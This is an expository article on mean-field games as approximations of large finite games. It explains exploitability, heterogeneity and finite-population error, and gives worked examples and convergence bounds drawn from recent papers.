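# Mean-field game approximations of large populations of differing agents, and their accuracy as the population grows

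## What is a mean-field game, and which game does it stand in for?

A mean-field game models a very large population of agents, each of which pursues its own reward and has no noticeable effect on the others by itself. Typical examples are drivers choosing routes, firms supplying one market and pedestrians crossing a busy square. Each agent is affected by the others only through some aggregate, such as the traffic on a road or the market price, so the model tracks one representative agent and the distribution of the population instead of every individual. The name comes from statistical physics, where physicists replace the separate forces of other particles on a given particle with their average, the mean field.

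Real populations are finite, and their members differ. A mean-field game replaces a game among N agents that is too large to solve directly. Its solution is useful only if it still works, at least approximately, when those N agents adopt it.

Games with negligible players were studied before the term "mean field games" existed. *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (Schmeidler, 1973) extended John Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria from finitely many players to a continuum, and showed that under a restriction on the payoffs there is an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise. Everyone in that model chooses once. In the 2000s, two groups independently added time and chance. Huang, Malhamé and Caines, who came from control engineering, wanted strategies that an agent could follow without watching everyone else (*Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, 2006). The mathematicians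 Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, whose main article appeared in 2007, coined the term "mean field games", as *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2025) recounts. The newer approach also has the technical advantage of using one representative agent and a distribution, so it doesn't have to define a continuum of players who all face independent random events, which is awkward to do rigorously (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, *Learning in Mean Field Games*, 2024).

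### The game among N agents

*Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, 2025) defines a game with N agents in a way that is general enough for everything that follows. Time runs in steps from 0 to a final time T, the horizon. At each step, agent i is in a state sᵢ (its position, say, or its stock of goods) and takes an action aᵢ. The lists of all N states and all N actions are written **s** and **a**. Agent i then receives a reward Rᵢ(**s**, **a**) and moves to a new state, drawn at random with probabilities Pᵢ(· | **s**, **a**). Both functions may also vary with time. Each agent can have its own rewards and dynamics, since R and P are indexed by i, and these can depend on every other agent's state and action.

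Agent i's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each action in each state at each time. Agent i's value is its expected total reward when everyone follows their policies. A list of N policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its value by switching policies while the others keep theirs. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by switching.

In this game an agent's policy depends only on its own state and the time. Restricting agents to such "decentralised" policies changes the game. Laurière and colleagues note that agents who could see everybody's state would in general reach different equilibria.

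Cont and Hu illustrate the definition with N firms that make the same product. Firm i holds a stock sᵢ of raw material, produces a quantity qᵢ and orders hᵢ more, so that its next stock is sᵢ − min(qᵢ, sᵢ) + hᵢ. The price p balances supply and demand:

Q₀ + (average of all qᵢ) = δ / p^σ

Here Q₀ is a fixed baseline supply per firm, δ sets the level of demand and σ its elasticity. The firm's reward in one step is

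(p − c₀)qᵢ − c₁qᵢ² − c₂hᵢ − (c₂ + c₃)·max(qᵢ − sᵢ, 0) − c₄sᵢ

The five coefficients cover production, the firm's effect on its own selling price, regular orders, the surcharge for emergency orders, and storage. They usually differ from firm to firm because firms have different technology, suppliers, and locations.

### Why large games resist solution

If all the other policies stay fixed, agent i faces a Markov decision process, an ordinary planning problem that standard methods solve. But the other agents are choosing their policies too. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that treating other learning agents as part of the environment is exact while their policies are frozen, but wrong during a training run in which all of them change at once.

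Finding an equilibrium means solving all N agents' planning problems together, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with N. A hundred agents with two actions each have 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) cites an earlier result that, in the worst case, any method that learns an approximate Nash equilibrium by sampling payoffs needs a number of samples exponential in the number of players. This holds even for games with a single round and two actions per player.

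Knowing all the payoffs in advance removes the sampling problem, but computing an equilibrium can still be hard. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that, even with only two players who take turns, it is PPAD-hard to find policies that do not change over time and are close to equilibrium from every starting state. PPAD-hard means at least as hard as a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no fast algorithm. A mean-field game removes the dependence on N, but Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) proved in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that mean-field equilibria can be just as hard to compute unless the game has some further helpful structure.

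### Symmetry and anonymity

The basic mean-field model covers only games with two special properties. The first is symmetry: all agents have the same reward function and the same dynamics, so the index i disappears from R and P. (Laurière calls this homogeneity.) The second is anonymity: an agent's reward and dynamics depend on how many others are in each state, and never on which ones. Formally, for any reordering τ of the agents,

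r(s, a, s₁, …, sₙ) = r(s, a, s_τ(1), …, s_τ(n))

where s and a are the agent's own state and action, n = N, and the same holds for the dynamics.

With both properties, the empirical distribution μᴺ can replace the list of agents' states, where μᴺ(s) is the number of agents in state s divided by N. A hundred agents with ten possible states can form 10¹⁰⁰ different lists, but only about 4.3 × 10¹² different empirical distributions. That is still far too many to plan for one by one, and the distribution also changes randomly from step to step. Assuming an infinite population removes this randomness.

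The pricing game is anonymous, because competitors affect a firm only through average output, but it is not symmetric, because the cost coefficients differ. The vector (c₀, …, c₄) is an example of an agent-specific parameter, or type, θ. Early in the theory's development, Huang and colleagues gave each agent a "dynamic parameter" from a finite list θ₁, …, θ_K and followed one distribution for each of the K classes. Cont and Hu do something similar, grouping firms with similar costs and giving each group's representative firm the average coefficients. Firms within a group still differ a little, so the model is slightly wrong about each of them, however many firms there are.

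Anonymity can also fail, for instance when a firm depends on one particular supplier. Grouping firms by cost does not solve this problem.

### The mean field and its equilibrium

Suppose that infinitely many identical agents all use the same policy π. The share of agents in each state is then no longer random, by the law of large numbers, and it evolves according to a fixed rule:

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) · πₜ(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a, μₜ), summed over all states s and actions a

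The share of agents in state s′ tomorrow is the sum, over all states and actions, of the share in that state today times the probability of taking that action there times the probability that the action leads to s′. The sequence μ₀, μ₁, …, μ_T is the mean field. In games like the pricing example, where rewards depend on other agents' actions as well as their states, the mean field is a distribution over pairs of states and actions.

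A mean-field equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) that meets two conditions. The policy π must be optimal for a single agent that faces the sequence μ and cannot influence it, and μ must be the sequence that arises when the whole population uses π. Finding an optimal π for a fixed μ means solving a Markov decision process, and computing μ from a fixed π is routine, at least over a finite horizon. Meeting both conditions at once is harder because π and μ depend on each other.

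An equilibrium need not be good for the population. Laurière and colleagues give a mean-field version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating has a payoff of 3 times the share of cooperators minus the share of defectors, and defecting has a payoff of 4 times the share of cooperators. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the share of cooperators, so in equilibrium everyone defects and gets 0. If everyone cooperated, each would get 3.

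The dynamic model has two common versions. In the finite-horizon version, described above, the starting distribution μ₀ is an input and the game ends at T. The optimal policy generally changes over time, even if the rules do not, because the population's distribution changes. This version suits an evacuation or a crowd on its way to a stadium. The stationary version has no end date, and rewards t steps ahead are weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Its equilibrium consists of one policy and one distribution, both of which stay constant over time even though individuals still move about. The distribution is part of the solution, not an input. Economists use this version to model an economy in a steady state.

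The stationary version also stands in for an N-player game. In the game that Yardim and colleagues pair with it, each of the N agents starts in a state drawn at random from the equilibrium distribution, and all of them then react to their empirical distribution. With finitely many agents, that distribution fluctuates, and whether the fluctuations die out or grow depends on the dynamics.

### Two roads

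The running example is a very small game in which every agent drives from the same start to the same destination and picks road A or road B. If a share x of the traffic takes A, the travel time is x on A and 2(1 − x) on B. Each agent makes one decision and there is no state to track, so a policy is just the probability of choosing A.

If x, the share of traffic on A, is below 2/3, then A has the lower cost, so every driver takes A and x would have to be 1, a contradiction. If x is above 2/3, B has the lower cost, so every driver takes B and x would have to be 0, which is also a contradiction. The two costs must therefore be equal, so x = 2(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. In the mean-field equilibrium, two thirds of the traffic takes A, and both roads have a cost of 2/3.

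When the two roads are equally good, every policy satisfies the optimality condition, including always taking B. The consistency condition then determines the policy, because 2/3 of the crowd takes A only if its members choose A with probability 2/3.

### Small changes in the crowd

A finite population never matches its mean field exactly, so the approximation works only if small differences in the distribution have small consequences. The usual guarantee is a Lipschitz condition, which requires that when the population distribution changes by some distance, rewards and transition probabilities change by at most a constant L times that distance. On the two roads, moving 3% of the traffic from A to B raises the reward for taking A by 0.03 and lowers the reward for taking B by 0.06, so L = 2 is enough if distance means the share of traffic moved.

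Without such a condition, there may be no equilibrium to approximate. Suppose A cost 0 when at most half the traffic used it and 2 otherwise, while B always cost 1. Every driver would prefer A when at most half the traffic used it and B when more did, so no split of traffic between them would be an equilibrium.

Distance between distributions has two common meanings. Total variation is the share of the population that would have to change state to turn one distribution into the other. Some authors, including Cont and Hu, use a formula that gives twice this number. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance agents would have to move, under the rearrangement that minimizes that average. If every firm holds 10 units of stock in one distribution and 11 in the other, the total variation is 1, the largest possible value, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is only one unit of stock.

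The choice of distance matters most when states are continuous. The empirical distribution of N agents is concentrated on at most N points, so its total variation distance from a smooth mean field is the maximum possible, however large N is. Its Wasserstein distance from the mean field can still be small. Cont and Hu therefore measure changes in the population by Wasserstein distance.

### Back to N agents

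Once the mean-field game is solved, every agent in the real population uses the policy of its group's representative, a step Cont and Hu call lifting. With a single group, all N agents use the same policy. Each agent needs to know its own state and the time, but doesn't have to observe or identify the others. This appealed to Huang and colleagues, who objected that exact Nash strategies would require each agent to know the states and parameters of all agents.

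When the two-road equilibrium is lifted to 100 drivers, each independently takes A with probability 2/3. On average about 67 do, but the number varies with a standard deviation of 4.7. Each car is also 1% of the traffic, whereas the mean-field calculation treated its share as zero. The lifted profile is therefore close to a Nash equilibrium but not exactly one. Exact equilibria do exist in small games like this. With three drivers, for example, two on A and one on B is an equilibrium, because each driver's cost is 2/3 and would rise if that driver switched. But someone would have to decide who takes B, which is unnecessary under lifting because every driver randomises.

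Mathematicians have studied two questions about the link between the games. The first is whether equilibria of the N-player game approach the mean-field equilibrium as N grows, which Laurière describes as generally the harder result to obtain. The second is whether the lifted profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the N-player game, and how small ε is. The second question matters more to someone who needs a strategy to give to players, and it makes sense even when nobody knows an exact equilibrium of the finite game.

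When agents differ, Cont and Hu make the mean-field approximation in two steps. They first replace the real agents with N agents who are identical within each group, which causes the heterogeneity error. They then replace those N agents with infinitely many, which causes the finite-population error. Adding more agents with the same mix of differences, while keeping the groups fixed, shrinks only the finite-population error.

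## How is distance from equilibrium measured?

When real agents adopt a mean-field policy, the result is rarely an exact Nash equilibrium. Researchers usually measure how far off it is by its exploitability, the most an agent could gain by changing its own policy while everyone else keeps theirs. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every agent's exploitability is zero.

### One agent's gain from switching

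For agent i in the N-player game, the formula is

Explᵢ(**π**) = max over π′ of Vᵢ(π′, **π**₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(**π**)

Here **π** is the list of all N policies, **π**₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's policy, and Vᵢ is agent i's value. The result can't be negative, because π′ can be the agent's current policy.

Mean-field exploitability belongs to a single policy π that the whole population uses:

Expl(π) = max over π′ of V(π′, μ^π) − V(π, μ^π)

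The sequence μ^π is the mean field that π produces, and V(π′, μ^π) is the expected reward of one agent who uses π′ in that population. The same μ^π appears in both terms because one agent among infinitely many can't shift the distribution. In the finite game, agent i's switch changes the distribution slightly, which changes every agent's rewards and state transitions.

Suppose every driver chooses between the two roads by tossing a fair coin. In the mean-field model, half the traffic takes each road, so A has a cost of 0.5, B has a cost of 1, and the average cost per driver is 0.75. A driver who always took A would have a cost of 0.5, so the 50:50 policy has a mean-field exploitability of 0.25. The equilibrium policy, which picks A with probability 2/3, has a mean-field exploitability of 0 because both roads then have a cost of 2/3.

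Now let N drivers use the equilibrium policy. A driver meets (N − 1) · 2/3 others on A on average, or (N − 1) · 1/3 others on B, and adds one more car to whichever road it takes. The expected costs are

A: (1 + (N − 1) · 2/3) / N = 2/3 + 1/(3N)

B: 2 · (1 + (N − 1) · 1/3) / N = 2/3 + 4/(3N)

The equilibrium policy takes A two times in three, so it costs 2/3 + 2/(3N) on average, and always taking A would save 1/(3N). With ten drivers, A costs 0.700, B costs 0.800 and the policy costs 0.733, which gives an exploitability of 0.033. A driver's own car slows B twice as much as it slows A, and the mean-field calculation left that out. (For the 50:50 policy, the figure with ten drivers is 0.275.)

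The gain depends on counting the driver's own car as part of the traffic, as the definitions in Cont and Hu and in Yardim and colleagues do. If x were the share among only the other N − 1 drivers, both roads would have an average cost of 2/3 and the gain would be zero.

Besides an agent's own weight, random fluctuations can make exploitability positive in the finite game when it is zero in the mean-field game. They cancel out on the two roads because travel times are linear in x. If A's travel time were x², its average would also include the variance of x, about 0.02 with ten drivers. Fluctuations can also grow over many steps. Yardim and colleagues construct a game whose mean-field equilibrium, once lifted, has an exploitability proportional to the horizon unless N is exponentially large in the horizon. Differences between agents are a third reason, since a policy that is optimal for the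 representative agent may be a poor one for some real agents.

Conversely, a policy can have zero exploitability in the N-player game but not in the mean-field game. *Risk-averse mean field games* (Cheng and Jaimungal, 2023) describes a game in which everyone starts in state 0 and can move to state 1 but never back. Moving early earns a bonus of 1. At the end, each agent loses 10 times the share of agents in the same state. All agents wait at first and then choose either state with equal probability, but if anyone has moved early, everyone else follows to state 1. An early mover therefore gains 1 but loses 10 at the end instead of about 5, so nobody gains by deviating and the N-player exploitability is 0. In the mean-field game, one early mover leaves the distribution unchanged, so the others still split evenly and moving early gains 1. The example needs agents who observe the whole population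 and react abruptly to a single defection, which the decentralised policies defined earlier don't allow.

In another of Cheng and Jaimungal's examples, agents choose between two places and are penalised for congestion and for randomising. With an even number of agents, sending half to each place is an exact equilibrium. A mean-field policy is the same for every agent, so it can split the population only by randomising. Its exploitability never falls below ln 2, or about 0.69.

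### Average and maximum

Each of the N agents has its own exploitability, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium the largest of these is at most ε. Cont and Hu instead bound the average, and warn that a small average does not guarantee that a profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that 100 drivers use the equilibrium policy, but one of them has to pay a toll on B that the mean-field model left out. The toll is worth 3 units of travel time. This driver takes B a third of the time and could save 1.003 by always taking A, while each of the other 99 could save 0.003. The average exploitability is 0.013, and the maximum is 75 times as large.

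An average does limit how many agents can have a lot to gain, since exploitability is never negative. If the average is 0.013, at most 1.3% of agents can gain 1 or more, which here means one driver. But a single agent could gain up to N times the average, so a given average limits individual gains less tightly as the population grows. The average equals every agent's exploitability when agents are alike, start from the same distribution and use the same policy, but differing agents can have different exploitabilities. A city that wants most drivers to follow its route advice can work with the average, but the driver with the toll can't tell from it how much they could gain.

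Conventions differ between fields. In work on two-player games, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call the sum of all players' gains NashConv and reserve "exploitability" for that sum divided by the number of players. For the 100 drivers, NashConv is 1.33. Comparing results from two papers requires knowing which of the three numbers each one reports.

### Different starting points

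Agents may also differ in where they start. Cont and Hu give every agent a fixed, known initial state, such as a firm's stock on the first day, and use the shares of agents in each initial state as μ₀. They then define mean-field exploitability for each initial state s separately and average the results:

Expl(π) = Σ μ₀(s) · max over π′ of [V(π′, μ^π; s) − V(π, μ^π; s)], summed over all states s

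where V(·, ·; s) is the expected reward of an agent that starts in s. The maximum is inside the sum, so agents with different starting points may deviate in different ways. Putting the maximum outside would require one deviation that is good on average over all of them.

The two versions agree if one permitted policy is best from every starting state. Such a policy always exists when agents may use any policy based on state and time, at least with finitely many states and actions, but it may not exist when the rules limit their policies. For example, in a one-step game, half the agents start in state 1, where action a earns 1 and action b earns 0, and the other half start in state 2, where the rewards are reversed. Everyone chooses by coin toss and earns 0.5 on average. If policies must treat both states alike, none has a higher average over the two states, so exploitability is 0 with the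 maximum outside. But an agent that knows it starts in state 1 can gain 0.5 by playing a, which is a permitted policy. Agents in the finite game would notice this, so Cont and Hu put the maximum inside.

When there are several groups, they calculate this number for each group, weight it by the group's share of the population, and add up the results. The total is still an average, so it can be small even when a few firms that start with an unusual stock could gain a lot.

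### Computing it

With finitely many states and actions, a computer can calculate mean-field exploitability exactly in three passes. It first computes μ₀, …, μ_T from the policy, using the update rule for the population. With this sequence fixed, it then finds the policy's own value. The last pass is backward induction, which finds the best possible value by starting at the end and working towards the beginning:

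Wₜ(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a, μₜ) + Σ p(s′ | s, a, μₜ) · Wₜ₊₁(s′) ], with W_{T+1} = 0 and the sum taken over all states s′

Wₜ(s) is the most that an agent in state s at time t can still earn. Exploitability is the average of W₀ over the initial distribution, minus the policy's value. With 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, computing W backward from the final step takes about 2.5 million multiplications, regardless of how many agents the model represents. Researchers therefore often use exploitability to track a solver's progress, although zero exploitability in the mean-field model does not by itself show how close the policy is to equilibrium in a population of 50.

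Distance from equilibrium is harder to measure in the finite game, because agent i's planning problem depends on where all the other agents are, which usually creates too many cases for backward induction. The practical alternative is to simulate the N agents, train a new policy for one of them by reinforcement learning while the others' policies stay fixed, and measure how much its reward increases.

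Such a policy is seldom the best possible one, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the true exploitability, apart from sampling noise. A large gain shows that the profile is far from equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that training found a poor policy.

Timbers and colleagues measured how much a learned response can miss in two-player zero-sum games where they could also calculate the exact answer. Their method, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, found between 86% and 99.6% of the exact NashConv in two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. On a large version of Texas hold'em with a limited set of bets, they compared it with "local best response", an older technique that looks a few moves ahead with a hand-written poker rule. The learned response found 69% of the exact value against an opponent who always calls and 99% against one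 who plays at random, while the older technique found 99% and 65%. Since each method gives a lower bound, it makes sense to try several and keep the largest gain.

Testing a strategy against a few ready-made alternatives is much weaker than training a response to beat it. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker using A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method. A strong program based on a different algorithm won 0.72 per game against the A2C agent. Responses trained specifically to beat that agent won 4.46 in total over the two seats, or about 2.2 per seat.

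Researchers often repeat the measurement during training. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), which studies a method that builds up a set of policies by adding best responses, reports approximate exploitability for two of its games, estimated by training new responses from scratch against saved versions of the policies. When an estimated curve like this falls, either the policies have improved or the later responses were worse, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

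Noise is a bigger problem in large populations because the gains from deviating are smaller. With 100 drivers, the equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0.0033, while travel times vary by several hundredths from day to day. Estimating the gain to within about 10% takes roughly 60,000 simulated trips with each policy. If an experimenter tries many responses and reports the best, that response also needs a new set of simulations, because the best of many noisy results probably overestimates the true gain.

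### What a deviating agent may see and do

The maximum in the definition is taken over a set of permitted policies, which differs between papers. Cont and Hu let a deviating agent see only its own state, whereas Cheng and Jaimungal let it see the states of all agents at every step. More information can only increase the possible gain, so Cheng and Jaimungal's requirement is stricter.

The difference can be large. With ten drivers, one who leaves last and has seen which roads the others took can cut their average travel time from 0.733 to 0.574 by always picking the quicker road. This gain of 0.16 is almost five times the 0.033 available to a driver who hasn't seen the others' choices. With 100 drivers, the two gains are about 0.055 and 0.003. In an infinite population, the last driver would see exactly the split that the model predicts and gain nothing, so mean-field exploitability is the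 same under both rules.

A simulator holds every agent's state, and it is easy to give the response too much of this information during training. Timbers and colleagues avoid the equivalent mistake in poker by giving their responder the opponent's strategy but not the opponent's cards. The search samples hands the opponent might hold.

Proofs often restrict the policies a deviator can use, for technical reasons. Cont and Hu require that policies change with the state at a rate of at most L_π. They show that this lowers mean-field exploitability by at most C/L_π, where the constant C depends on the horizon, the states, and how sharply rewards and dynamics respond to an agent's own state and action. Cheng and Jaimungal prove a similar result for the finite game. If agents react continuously to the population's distribution, letting a deviator use any policy, not only continuous ones, changes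 its exploitability by an amount that vanishes as N grows. They also note that restricted exploitability can be negative if an agent's current policy is outside the permitted set.

### Units and objectives

Exploitability has the same units as reward. If one unit of travel time is half an hour, the ten drivers could each save one minute, and multiplying all rewards by 100 would multiply the exploitability by 100. Longer games also have larger total rewards. Yardim and colleagues keep the reward in each step between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than H over H steps, and an exploitability proportional to H is the worst possible, up to a constant factor. In a discounted game with discount factor γ, the maximum total reward is 1/(1 − γ).

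Percentages help only a little, because they depend on how much unavoidable travel time is counted. The ten drivers could save 4.5% of their travel time, but if every trip also included 5 units of unavoidable driving, the same saving would be 0.6%. Comparing with a simple policy is often more informative, since few readers can judge a NashConv value on its own. Timbers and colleagues found that their A2C agent had a NashConv of 4.78 in Leduc poker, slightly worse than the 4.74 of an agent that played at random.

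Some papers also measure exploitability in a modified game. *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (Ocello, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2025) studies the stationary version and holds the population at the stationary distribution that the policy produces. Its objective includes an entropy term with weight η, which favours randomised policies and makes the game easier to solve. A policy with zero exploitability under this objective is an equilibrium of the modified game. In the two-road example with η = 0.1, this policy takes A with probability 0.647 instead of 0.667 and has an ordinary mean-field exploitability of 0.021.

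Ocello and colleagues argue that such a bias is acceptable if it is no larger than the error from the finite population. In this example the two are equal at about 16 drivers. With more drivers, the entropy term causes the larger error, so η would have to shrink as the population grows.

### Small exploitability far from equilibrium

A profile with small exploitability need not resemble any equilibrium. Cheng and Jaimungal stress that, without strong assumptions, this is true even if the game has only one equilibrium. Suppose that cooperating pays 3x and defecting pays 3x + 0.01, where x is the share of the population that cooperates. In the only equilibrium, everyone defects and gets 0.01. If everyone cooperates, each gets 3 and could gain only 0.01 by defecting, so the exploitability is just 0.01. But the actions in this profile are as far from equilibrium as possible, and the payoffs are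 almost as far.

Whether exploitability is an adequate measure depends on the purpose. Someone who assigns policies to agents mainly wants them to have little reason to deviate, which is what exploitability measures. An economist predicting a population's behavior needs more, because many different profiles may have equally small exploitability. Cheng and Jaimungal defend the measure by arguing that real populations reach equilibrium only approximately. In their view, a good mean-field model should have a matching approximate equilibrium, with similar exploitability, for each approximate equilibrium of the finite game.

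The size of a possible gain also doesn't measure how hard the gain is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both programs are as exploitable as a chess program can be, so the researchers suggest recording how much training a response needs before it starts to win. This measure could also be useful for large populations, since a driver is unlikely to abandon a route plan for a gain that takes a supercomputer to find.

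### Risk-averse agents

All the formulas so far use expected rewards, but some agents care more about bad outcomes. A driver with a train to catch might judge each road by the average of its slowest 10% of trips. When ten drivers use the equilibrium policy, this average is 0.93 for A and 1.30 for B, because travel times fluctuate twice as much on B. The driver can gain 0.126 by always taking A, nearly four times as much as a driver who cares only about the mean can gain. In the mean-field model, travel times don't fluctuate, and the gain is zero for both drivers.

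The average of the worst outcomes is known as average value-at-risk. For a random cost Z and a share κ of worst outcomes, it equals

min over q of { q + E[max(Z − q, 0)] / κ }

The average value-at-risk equals the ordinary mean when κ = 1, and smaller values of κ give more weight to bad outcomes. Cheng and Jaimungal use it in backward induction, where an agent at each step adds its current cost to the average value-at-risk of its future costs. In their worked formula, the risk measure applies only to randomness in how states change. The formula takes an ordinary average over agents' random choices of action, which are the only source of randomness on the two roads.

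When agents care about risk, exploitability can mean two things. "End exploitability" is the policy's risk-adjusted cost, seen from the start, minus the lowest cost the agent could have achieved. "Total stepwise exploitability" is the sum of the losses from failing to make the best choice at each step, assuming optimal play from then on, with each loss averaged over the states the agent actually reaches. The two are equal for agents who care only about the mean.

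End exploitability and stepwise exploitability can differ greatly for risk-averse agents. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of an unavoidable cost of 10, and otherwise chooses between a cost of 0 and a cost of 5. If it considers only the worst 10% of outcomes, its risk-adjusted cost is 10 whatever it chooses. Always choosing 5 therefore has an end exploitability of 0, even though it adds an avoidable cost of 5 in 90% of cases. Stepwise exploitability includes this avoidable cost. Cheng and Jaimungal therefore suggest either using stepwise exploitability or mixing the risk measure with the ordinary mean so that good outcomes also count. If the mean has half the weight in this example, the end exploitability rises to 2.25.

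They prove that end exploitability never exceeds the stepwise total, which weights later steps more heavily. The reverse bound is weak. With κ = 0.1, half the weight on the mean and ten periods, it allows the stepwise total to be more than two billion times the end exploitability.

For lifted profiles, however, each agent's exploitability in the finite game approaches its mean-field value as N grows, under either definition, provided that all agents share the same dynamics and attitude to risk and that both depend continuously on the population.

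## How fast does the error shrink when all agents are alike?

When all agents have the same rewards and dynamics, only the finite-population error remains. In a game with finitely many states and a fixed horizon, this error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N if the rewards and transition probabilities satisfy a Lipschitz condition. At that rate, cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many agents. The error shrinks much faster in some games, but it can shrink more slowly than 1/√N when states are continuous, because the empirical distribution of N agents then approaches the mean field more slowly.

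### Why the lifted policy nearly works

Suppose N identical agents draw their starting states independently from μ₀. All of them use a mean-field equilibrium policy π, except one, which may use another policy π′. The proof compares this agent's expected total reward with what π′ would earn in the infinite population. If the two totals are close for every π′, including π itself, then a deviation that gains nothing in the mean-field game can gain only a little in the finite one. Yardim and colleagues carry out this argument with explicit constants.

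It begins with sampling noise. At the start, the share of agents in a given state is an average of N independent zeros and ones, so its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√N). That is 5 percentage points for 100 agents and half a point for 10,000. Adding up the absolute errors over all states gives a distance between the empirical distribution and the mean field (twice the total variation). Its expected value is at most

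c = 1.25 · |S| / √N

where |S| is the number of states. The same bound covers the new noise at every later step. Given everybody's current state, the agents move independently, so the next shares scatter around their expected values by at most c on average. Independence is essential here. If one storm delayed all drivers at once, adding more drivers would not average the delay away.

But the expected values are also slightly off, because they depend on the actual population today and not on the mean field. Let D_h be the expected distance between the empirical distribution and the mean field at step h. Then

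D_{h+1} ≤ L · D_h + c

L is the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can multiply the distance between two populations that use the same policy. Since D₀ ≤ c, it follows that D_h ≤ c · (1 + L + … + L^h). With L = 0.5, the distance never exceeds 2c, because each step at least halves the error carried over from earlier steps. With L = 1, it can reach 21c after 20 steps, and with L = 1.5, almost 10,000c.

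The deviator barely changes this. It is one agent in N, so its choice of policy shifts the expected shares at the next step by at most K_a/N, where K_a is the largest effect an agent's change of action can have on its own next-state probabilities. Later steps can also multiply this shift by L, but it starts at order 1/N, far below the sampling noise.

What remains is to turn distances into rewards. At step h the agent faces a slightly different population from the one in the mean-field model, which changes its expected reward by at most L_μ · D_h. It may also be in a different state, because earlier differences in the population affected its moves. Each earlier step adds at most K_μ times that step's distance to the gap between the agent's state probabilities in the two games, and half of this gap counts, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over H steps, the totals therefore differ by at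 most

Σ [ L_μ · D_h + (K_μ/2) · (D₀ + … + D_{h−1}) ], summed over h = 0, …, H − 1

Every D_h is of order 1/√N, and so is the sum. Applying the inequality to π and to the best deviation shows that exploitability in the N-player game exceeds mean-field exploitability by at most the two differences combined.

### The finite-horizon bound

The theorem of Yardim and colleagues also covers policies that solve the mean-field game only approximately. If a policy has mean-field exploitability ε₀, then every agent's exploitability in the N-player game with H steps is at most

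2ε₀ + C₁/√N + C₂/N

C₁ = 1.25 · |S| · [ (2L_μ + L_s/2) · Σ G_h + K_μ · Σ (G₀ + … + G_{h−1}) ]

C₂ = K_a · [ L_μ · Σ G_{h−1} + K_μ · Σ (G₀ + … + G_{h−2}) ]

Here G_h stands for 1 + L + … + L^h, or zero if h is negative, and all the sums again run from h = 0 to H − 1. The number 1.25 is the square root of half the circle constant. The other constants describe the game:

| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
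| L_μ | largest change in reward per unit of distance between two population distributions |
| L_s | largest difference in reward between two states, with the same action and population (at most 1) |
| K_μ | largest change in next-state probabilities per unit of distance between two population distributions |
| K_s, K_a | largest change in next-state probabilities when only the agent's state, or only its action, changes (at most 2 each) |
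| L | stretching factor of one step, never more than K_μ + (K_s + K_a)/2 |

Two terms are larger than they need to be. The argument above gives ε₀ instead of 2ε₀. It also avoids the L_s term, which comes from a separate estimate that Yardim and colleagues use for the agent that doesn't deviate.

The horizon H matters more. The bound grows like H² for L below 1, like H³ for L = 1, and exponentially for L above 1. If L = 1.5, each extra step multiplies the number of agents needed for the same guarantee by about 2.25. For some games the actual error, and not just the bound, grows exponentially.

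In easier games the bound can be extremely loose. For example, in a game with 10 states and 20 steps where the population affects rewards (L_μ = 0.5, L_s = 1) but not the agents' moves, K_μ = 0 and L = 1, so C₁ is about 3,950. The bound then guarantees that nobody can gain more than 1, which is 5% of the largest possible total reward, only if there are at least 15.6 million agents.

A direct calculation for the same game gives a much smaller number. No agent's moves depend on the others, so the agents' states stay independent, and the empirical distribution at each step is that of N independent draws from the mean field. Its expected distance from the mean field is at most √(|S|/N) at every step, so the error does not accumulate. The possible gain is at most about 2 · L_μ · H · √(|S|/N), which is below 1 with roughly 4,000 agents. Most of the difference arises because the general proof adds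 new noise at every step, even though earlier noise does not persist in this game. The theorem is therefore good evidence about how the error scales with N, but a poor way to choose N for a particular application.

### The stationary bound

In the stationary version, the agents start from the equilibrium distribution and the game has no end, so an unlimited number of errors could build up. Yardim and colleagues therefore assume that one step of the dynamics never increases the distance between two populations (L is at most 1). The expected distance from the equilibrium distribution then grows at most linearly, and after t steps it is no more than 2(t + 1)√|S|/√N. Discounting outweighs linear growth, and exploitability in the N-player game is at most

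2ε₀ + (K_a/(2N) + 2√|S|/√N) · (L_μ/2 + K_μ)/(1 − γ)³ + (2√|S|/√N) · (L_μ + L_s/2)/(1 − γ)²

The steps of the proof support this formula for discount factors γ of at least 1/2, which includes nearly all values used in practice.

The powers of 1 − γ come from adding up discounted errors. A distance that grows like t + 1 has the discounted sum 1/(1 − γ)². The drift in the agent's own state probabilities accumulates all the earlier distances, so it grows like t²/2, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million, although no agent can earn more than 100 in total. Patient agents therefore need a very large population before the guarantee becomes useful. If L exceeds 1, even the rate 1/√N can fail.

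### Smooth costs and kinks

In the two-road example, the lifted equilibrium has an exploitability of 1/(3N). This shrinks faster than 1/√N because fluctuations in traffic cancel when costs are linear.

Curved costs behave almost as well. Suppose that every driver takes A with probability p and that A costs f(x), where f has a continuous second derivative. For a driver on A, the average cost is approximately

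f(p) + [ f′(p) · (1 − p) + ½ f″(p) · p(1 − p) ] / N

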